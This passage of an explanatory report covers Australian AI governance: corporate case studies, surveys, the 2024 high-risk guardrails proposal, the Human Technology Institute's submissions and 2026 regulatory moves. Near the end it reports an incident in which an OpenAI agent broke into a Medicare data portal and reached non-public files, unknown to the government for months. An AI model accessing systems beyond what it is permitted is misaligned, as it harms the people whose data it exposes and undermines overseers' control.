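Atlassian found that long and complex forms discouraged staff from completing its review of new AI uses, so it shortened the template and simplified the questions. Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, replaced its AI risk council because the council duplicated privacy and security checks and did not scale well. The new council considers only risks specific to AI. These case studies from the guide help show what makes a procedure workable, but they don't measure whether it prevented any harm.

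### Employees' experience of AI

Surveys of leaders leave out most of the people who work with AI. The institute studied workers' experience in *Invisible Bystanders* (2024), which the AICD guide cites for the finding that companies often do little to involve employees when they introduce AI. The institute's *AI Corporate Governance Program* lists two publications on the subject from 2025: *Disconnected AI*, on the unmet expectations of consumers and workers, and *From Invisible to Involved*, a guide to consulting workers.

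Consulting staff can help a company find problems with an AI system earlier. In the hiring example, recruiters might notice strange rankings months before a pattern appeared in the figures. They are more likely to report the problem if someone has asked for their opinion and explained how to object.

The Fair Work Act and most industry awards and workplace agreements also require employers to consult staff about major changes likely to have significant effects on them, such as job losses or different hours. A ranking tool that left recruiters' jobs much as they were might not meet that test, in which case the company could legally introduce it without consulting them.

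### Surveys since 2023

The institute surveyed 419 directors, senior executives and other decision-makers in late 2025. According to the AICD guide, 90 per cent of organisations were using or planning to use AI, up from 64 per cent in the first survey. Nearly a third were already using agentic AI, which can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

The survey also asked who was primarily responsible for making sure that AI operated safely and lawfully. Respondents most often named chief executives (52.9 per cent), followed by technology and data executives (46.1 per cent). Only 21.8 per cent named the board. Respondents could name more than one role, and the answers total well over 100 per cent, so many organisations evidently share the responsibility. That can work if they define each person's part, but it also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else is checking.

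In the Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025), nearly nine in ten of the 344 respondents said their organisation used AI. The Human Technology Institute's similar figure of 90 per cent also includes organisations that were only planning to use it.

Neither figure is likely to describe the typical Australian business, since small enterprises make up 98 per cent of the total, according to the Governance Institute of Australia. The AICD guide cites estimates from the government's National AI Centre that 82 per cent of organisations with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI in 2025, but only 33 per cent of micro-businesses.

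The evidence on governance is harder to compare. Almost half of the Governance Institute's respondents had received no AI training, and 64 per cent said their organisation had yet to offer any. Of those who answered a question about return on investment, 93 per cent could not measure it effectively. These results show that many companies adopted AI without much preparation, but not whether the share with no AI governance has fallen from the third that Davis reported in 2024. A company can have good safeguards and still measure its returns poorly, or the reverse.

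### Voluntary guidance and enforcement

The directors' guide is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without penalty unless something goes wrong and a regulator finds out. The institute's own 2023 findings support this concern, since leaders knew about the risks but mostly did not act. The Human Technology Institute (2025) cites research by KPMG and Nicole Gillespie of the University of Melbourne in which only 30 per cent of Australians considered current safeguards sufficient, while 71 per cent wanted government and industry to regulate advanced AI together.

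Davis argues that although the guidance may be voluntary, following it prepares a company to meet duties that courts and regulators can already enforce. He worried that public calls for AI regulation led directors to assume that no law applied yet.

Events in 2026 give this answer some support. In *ASIC v Bekier*, a Federal Court case, Justice Michael Lee saw nothing inherently wrong with directors getting help from AI, but warned against "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer summaries without an agreed policy. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority told the banks, insurers and superannuation funds it supervises to assign responsibility for each AI system from design to decommissioning. For those companies, the institute's advice is close to what the regulator already expects.

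But existing law can be hard for people harmed by AI to use. Directors owe their duties to the company, so a rejected job applicant could not rely on them. The applicant could complain under discrimination law, but would first have to learn that software had ranked the applications and then find evidence that it treated some group unfairly. The new privacy disclosures may help with the first step, but not the second. Regulators can bring cases themselves, but the Bunnings and Kmart cases show how slow that can be. Existing law therefore gives careful companies a good reason to improve their governance, but it does less to deter careless ones.

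The Governance Institute of Australia argues that small businesses cannot provide the same assurance as large corporations, and reports that some companies have taken older systems offline because suppliers had added AI features that nobody could switch off. It suggests that the government could regulate the design of AI products instead. The directors' guide tells boards to examine their suppliers but leaves accountability with the organisation that uses the product. That is reasonable for a bank, which has the staff to test what it buys and the bargaining power to change the contract. A shop with six employees has neither, so probably only a legal duty on the developer would get the product fixed.

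## Drafting a law for high-risk AI

In September 2024 the federal government proposed legal duties for the developers of high-risk AI and the organisations that deploy it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper contained ten "mandatory guardrails", a test for deciding which systems are high-risk, and three options for putting the guardrails into law. The department's main complaints about existing law were that much of it applies to deployers, who may not know how the developer trained a system, and that much of it takes effect only after someone has suffered harm.

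Under the guardrails, developers and deployers would have to:

1. publish who is accountable for the system and how they will comply with the law
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, interacts with them or generates content
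7. give people a way to complain or challenge a decision
8. share information about data, models and risks with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess and certify their compliance.

The department also published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with nearly the same contents, so that companies could prepare. The main difference is that the standard recommends that organisations consult the people a system may affect.

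| Route into law | What Parliament would do | Who would enforce it | Main drawbacks, according to the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector-by-sector amendments | Add the guardrails to existing laws where needed | Existing regulators | Gaps, inconsistent rules and slow progress |
| Framework law | Define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend other laws to apply them | Existing regulators | Reaches only as far as those other laws, so it may miss developers |
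| AI Act | Put the definitions, duties and enforcement in a single law | An independent AI regulator, either new or existing | Possible duplication, and the time and cost of setting up the regulator |

A framework law would not bind anyone by itself. A bank, for example, would have to follow the guardrails only after Parliament had amended a law on banking or consumer protection to apply them.

The institute responded on 4 October 2024. Farthing and colleagues preferred technology-neutral law as the main response to AI. But they took no view on the government's overall mix of laws and advised only on how to write the specific law it was considering.

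### Defining high risk

The government proposed to judge a system's risk by its likely effects on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, on groups, and on society as a whole. It would also consider how severe and extensive those effects were. The European Union's AI Act and Canada's draft law instead list uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement.

Farthing and colleagues preferred the government's approach and gave two examples of how a list could misclassify AI tools. A tool that manages a hospital's stationery is unlikely to hurt a patient, but a list that covered all of healthcare would classify it as high-risk. A list could also omit a supermarket tool that matches customers' faces to their social media profiles to record their shopping habits without permission, because supermarkets seem harmless. They also expected companies to argue over the boundaries of each category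 or make false claims about where they would use a system.

Their alternative is a matrix of factors. Use in a hospital or by the police, a threat to human rights, a risk of financial loss and a danger to democracy would each count towards a high-risk rating without settling it. Safeguards and public benefits would count against one. The new law would define harm using the human rights recognised in federal law. Adopting a definition of AI from another major jurisdiction, such as the EU, would help companies that work in several countries.

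The stationery example is a good argument against a crude list, but not against the EU's, which exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Counting pens would probably qualify. Farthing and colleagues argue that exceptions take away a list's only attraction, its simplicity. Even so, a list with exceptions may be easier to use than a matrix that gives no weights. An employer that ranks job applicants with software can see that recruitment is on the list. Under the matrix, it would have to weigh eight factors, and its lawyers might conclude either that the software is high-risk or that it isn't.

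Counting benefits is also a problem because a public benefit, though it can be a good reason to allow a risky system, is a poor reason to excuse the system from testing. A cancer-screening tool could save many lives and still miss tumours more often in some groups of patients. Under the matrix, the tool's developer could argue that its benefits put it below the threshold.

In November 2024, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended a compromise that supplemented general principles with a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses. This approach would settle the easy cases quickly and could still cover the supermarket tool.

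### Checking the rating

The developer or deployer would rate its own system first. Farthing and colleagues proposed letting it ask a regulator or another independent body to confirm or change the rating. They pointed out that an honest mistake might lead a company to skip important safeguards or pay for ones it did not need. Review could be compulsory for some uses, such as weapons.

The proposal shares the model law's weakness on self-rating. Review would be voluntary, so it would mostly help careful companies. A company that suspected its rating was too low would have little reason to ask for a review.

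The institute also wanted the minister to be able to declare a technology high-risk or prohibited if it restricted human rights without justification. Its example was software that claims to read people's emotions or sexual orientation from their faces, when used to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. This power would let the government deal with a new danger without waiting for Parliament to pass another Act.

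### Defence and national security

The government proposed to treat defence and national security separately, as the United States and the EU do. Farthing and colleagues opposed a broad exemption because these agencies may use AI for weapons and intrusive surveillance, where errors can do the most damage. They proposed that an agency that could not safely meet a particular duty should apply to an independent body for an exception, much as police apply for a warrant. The agency might argue that a transparency rule would expose a secret operation.

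They cited the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 as a precedent. The Chief of the Defence Force can declare specific exemptions from that Act, for example from the duty to report deaths and injuries immediately during overseas operations. The rest of the Act still applies. The Act shows that narrow exemptions can work in defence, but it is not a precedent for independent review, because the Chief needs only a minister's approval.

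### Retirement plans and consultation

Farthing and colleagues proposed two additional guardrails. One would require a plan for safely retiring a high-risk system. The plan would cover deleting personal data, keeping necessary records, protecting other systems that depend on the AI, and telling users in good time. Customers who had paid for a health-monitoring app, for example, might be due compensation or a replacement service.

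They were less sure about a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous system in an emergency, which Husic had raised as a possibility. It could be a last line of defence, but they thought testing and oversight should stop a system from becoming that dangerous. They asked the government to consider the idea further.

The other new guardrail would require government agencies to consult the people a high-risk system may affect. Consultation would be especially important for First Nations people, because generative AI can imitate Indigenous art or reuse cultural knowledge without permission. Developers could learn from communities which data to leave out. The institute asked the government to consider a similar duty for companies, but recognised that proper consultation is expensive for small businesses and that some companies might consult only for show.

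It did not propose exempting small businesses from the guardrails. It argued that many of their everyday uses of AI, such as data entry and marketing, would probably not be high-risk, and that they needed practical guidance for the rest. As under the model law, a small business could rely on the developer's tests if it kept to the stated conditions of use, but would have to run its own tests if it significantly altered the product or used it for something else.

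### Audits and New York City's Local Law 144

The government had not decided who should certify compliance. Farthing and colleagues thought self-assessment was not enough and suggested independent auditors for most high-risk systems and a regulator for the most dangerous ones. But they warned that no Australian industry yet had mature AI auditing. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was less than a year old, and experts were still working out what complying with it meant.

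New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires impartial audits for bias in automated hiring tools. According to reports cited in the submission, companies sidestepped the requirements and failed to publish audits with poor results.

The institute concluded that the government should work out in detail how audits would operate before making them compulsory. That would help with vague standards but do less to prevent avoidance, because under the institute's proposal a company could avoid an audit by rating its hiring tool as low-risk. Random checks of low-risk ratings would therefore be as important as the quality of the audits.

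### Liability and the right to sue

Under the institute's proposal, deployers would be presumed liable for unjustified harm from their AI-assisted decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Both developers and deployers would have to take "reasonable steps" to follow the guardrails, a standard that Australian companies already know from other laws.

A regulator could order a company to fix a breach or pay a civil penalty. The institute also proposed a "piggy-back" provision, modelled on section 39(1) of Victoria's human rights charter. It would let someone who already had a legal claim use a breach of the guardrails to support it, but would not create a new right to sue.

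Farthing and colleagues imagined a bank that assesses a small company's credit with a tool it has not tested properly. The tool is accurate for companies with turnover above $10 million but often wrong about smaller ones. The bank refuses credit and the company loses money. The company could already sue the bank for failing to use the care and skill of a prudent banker, and the provision would let the company rely on the inadequate testing as part of its case.

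They had reservations about a separate right to sue because the guardrails are procedures. A company can break one without hurting anybody, so people who had suffered no loss might bring cases. The piggy-back provision, however, would not help a person without an existing claim, even if a company had ignored every guardrail. That person would have to rely on the regulator.

The submission also suggested reducing the liability of companies that had complied in good faith. This would encourage compliance, but a system that had passed every test could still harm someone, who might then receive less compensation. A smaller regulatory penalty would be a fairer reward, because it would not reduce the injured person's compensation.

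### Framework law or AI Act

Farthing and colleagues considered either a framework law or an AI Act suitable if the government drafted it carefully. They thought relying on sector-by-sector amendments would produce inconsistent rules. If the government chose an AI Act, they preferred a law closer to Canada's bill than to the EU's law, because the Canadian bill was simpler. That bill lapsed in January 2025.

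They also argued that Australians could no longer count on benefiting from European rules. Meta had told Parliament that its European users could refuse to let it train AI on their personal data. It had not offered Australians the same choice because Australian law did not require it.

The Senate committee preferred an AI Act. The department's own analysis gives the best argument for one, which is that an AI Act could put duties directly on developers and enforce them consistently. A framework law could do this only where other laws already covered developers or Parliament extended those laws to them. This difference matters for the institute's proposals because they rely on developers to test their products and tell deployers about the products' limits.

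General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, is harder to classify because it has so many uses. The government proposed to apply guardrails to all such models, and the committee wanted them on its list of high-risk uses. The institute had not settled its position and deferred to specialists such as the Gradient Institute, an AI research organisation.

By September 2025 the institute had chosen a framework law. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) described it as part of a "third way" between a permissive American approach and detailed European legislation. The law would contain the presumption of liability, along with default definitions and duties that other laws could depart from. The submission did not explain how the presumption would work if the framework took effect only through other laws.

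### The case for lighter rules

The submission responded to the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In an interim report that August, the Commission had recommended pausing the guardrails while the government looked for gaps in existing law. It estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over ten years, and warned that badly designed regulation could discourage investment without making anyone safer.

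The Commission reasonably wanted existing law checked first, because more duties add cost for little benefit if privacy or consumer law already deals with a problem. Davis and colleagues agreed that the government should look for gaps, but wanted a quick review of the most serious risks while work on the guardrails continued. They objected that the Commission had estimated the gains from AI without a comparable estimate of the harm.

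Their main example was Robodebt, which they acknowledged was not AI. The government expected the scheme to save $1.7 billion, but it led to $2.4 billion in payouts. A better example was the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models in use. The national auditor found in 2025 that 74 per cent of them lacked a completed data ethics assessment. A large agency had therefore put AI into use without finishing basic checks, though this does not prove that the models harmed anyone.

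Davis and colleagues also warned that delay could lead the government to legislate hastily after a crisis. The institute gave the submission to a parliamentary committee on 26 September 2025, along with an article titled "Australia Needs Regulatory Certainty for Artificial Intelligence", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*.

### The National AI Plan and the 2026 inquiry

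The government did not go ahead with the guardrails. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 treated existing laws as sufficient to protect Australians' rights and safety, according to *Unfair trading practices*, a University of Sydney submission on consumer law. In its April 2026 response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) promised "ongoing review and adaptation of laws". This approach is closest to the sector-by-sector one, which the department had warned would probably leave gaps.

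The government did create an AI Safety Institute. When ministers announced it in November 2025, Davis told UTS that uncertainty about how to use AI safely had discouraged many companies from investing. He wanted the institute to give them practical guidance and remain independent of vested interests.

In 2026 the Human Technology Institute also worked on narrower laws. In a June submission on changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disability, it objected to the "unprecedented scope" of the automated decisions that the bill would allow. According to its *Our recent policy submissions*, the institute asked for stronger legal safeguards, human oversight and meaningful review of decisions. These requests resemble the guardrails on oversight and complaints but apply to a single scheme.

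A Senate inquiry into AI and data centres took up wider questions that year. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) addressed the effects on communities, industry, water and energy. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to Inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) argued that Australia was unprepared for the social problems that the largest AI companies were already causing. Outside the inquiry, Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay wrote in The Nightly in July that Australia should not lower its standards to compete, or put off difficult questions.

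### The Medicare breach and the November proposals

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). The government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

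On 10 November Albanese and other ministers announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory safety and security rules. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator could impose large penalties on companies that broke the rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

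The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. One was for agencies to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Accepting it commits the government only to considering these changes. In 2024 the institute thought criminal penalties were excessive except in very serious cases of defying a regulator or court.

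The plan would fill a gap in the ten guardrails proposed in 2024. These would have required deployers to report serious failures to developers, but placed no general duty on developers to report incidents to the government. OpenAI might therefore have followed all ten and still said nothing until September.

The timing fits the institute's warning about legislating after a crisis, though it is too early to say whether the law will be bad. Finding enough skilled people to test the models could be hard. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan. The institute had raised a similar concern about a shortage of auditors.

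The November plan is also much narrower than the guardrails proposed in 2024. It covers the companies that build the most powerful models, while the guardrails also applied to banks, employers and agencies that use ordinary AI to make decisions about people. If the legislation covers only those companies, the bank in the institute's example would have no new duty to test its credit tool.
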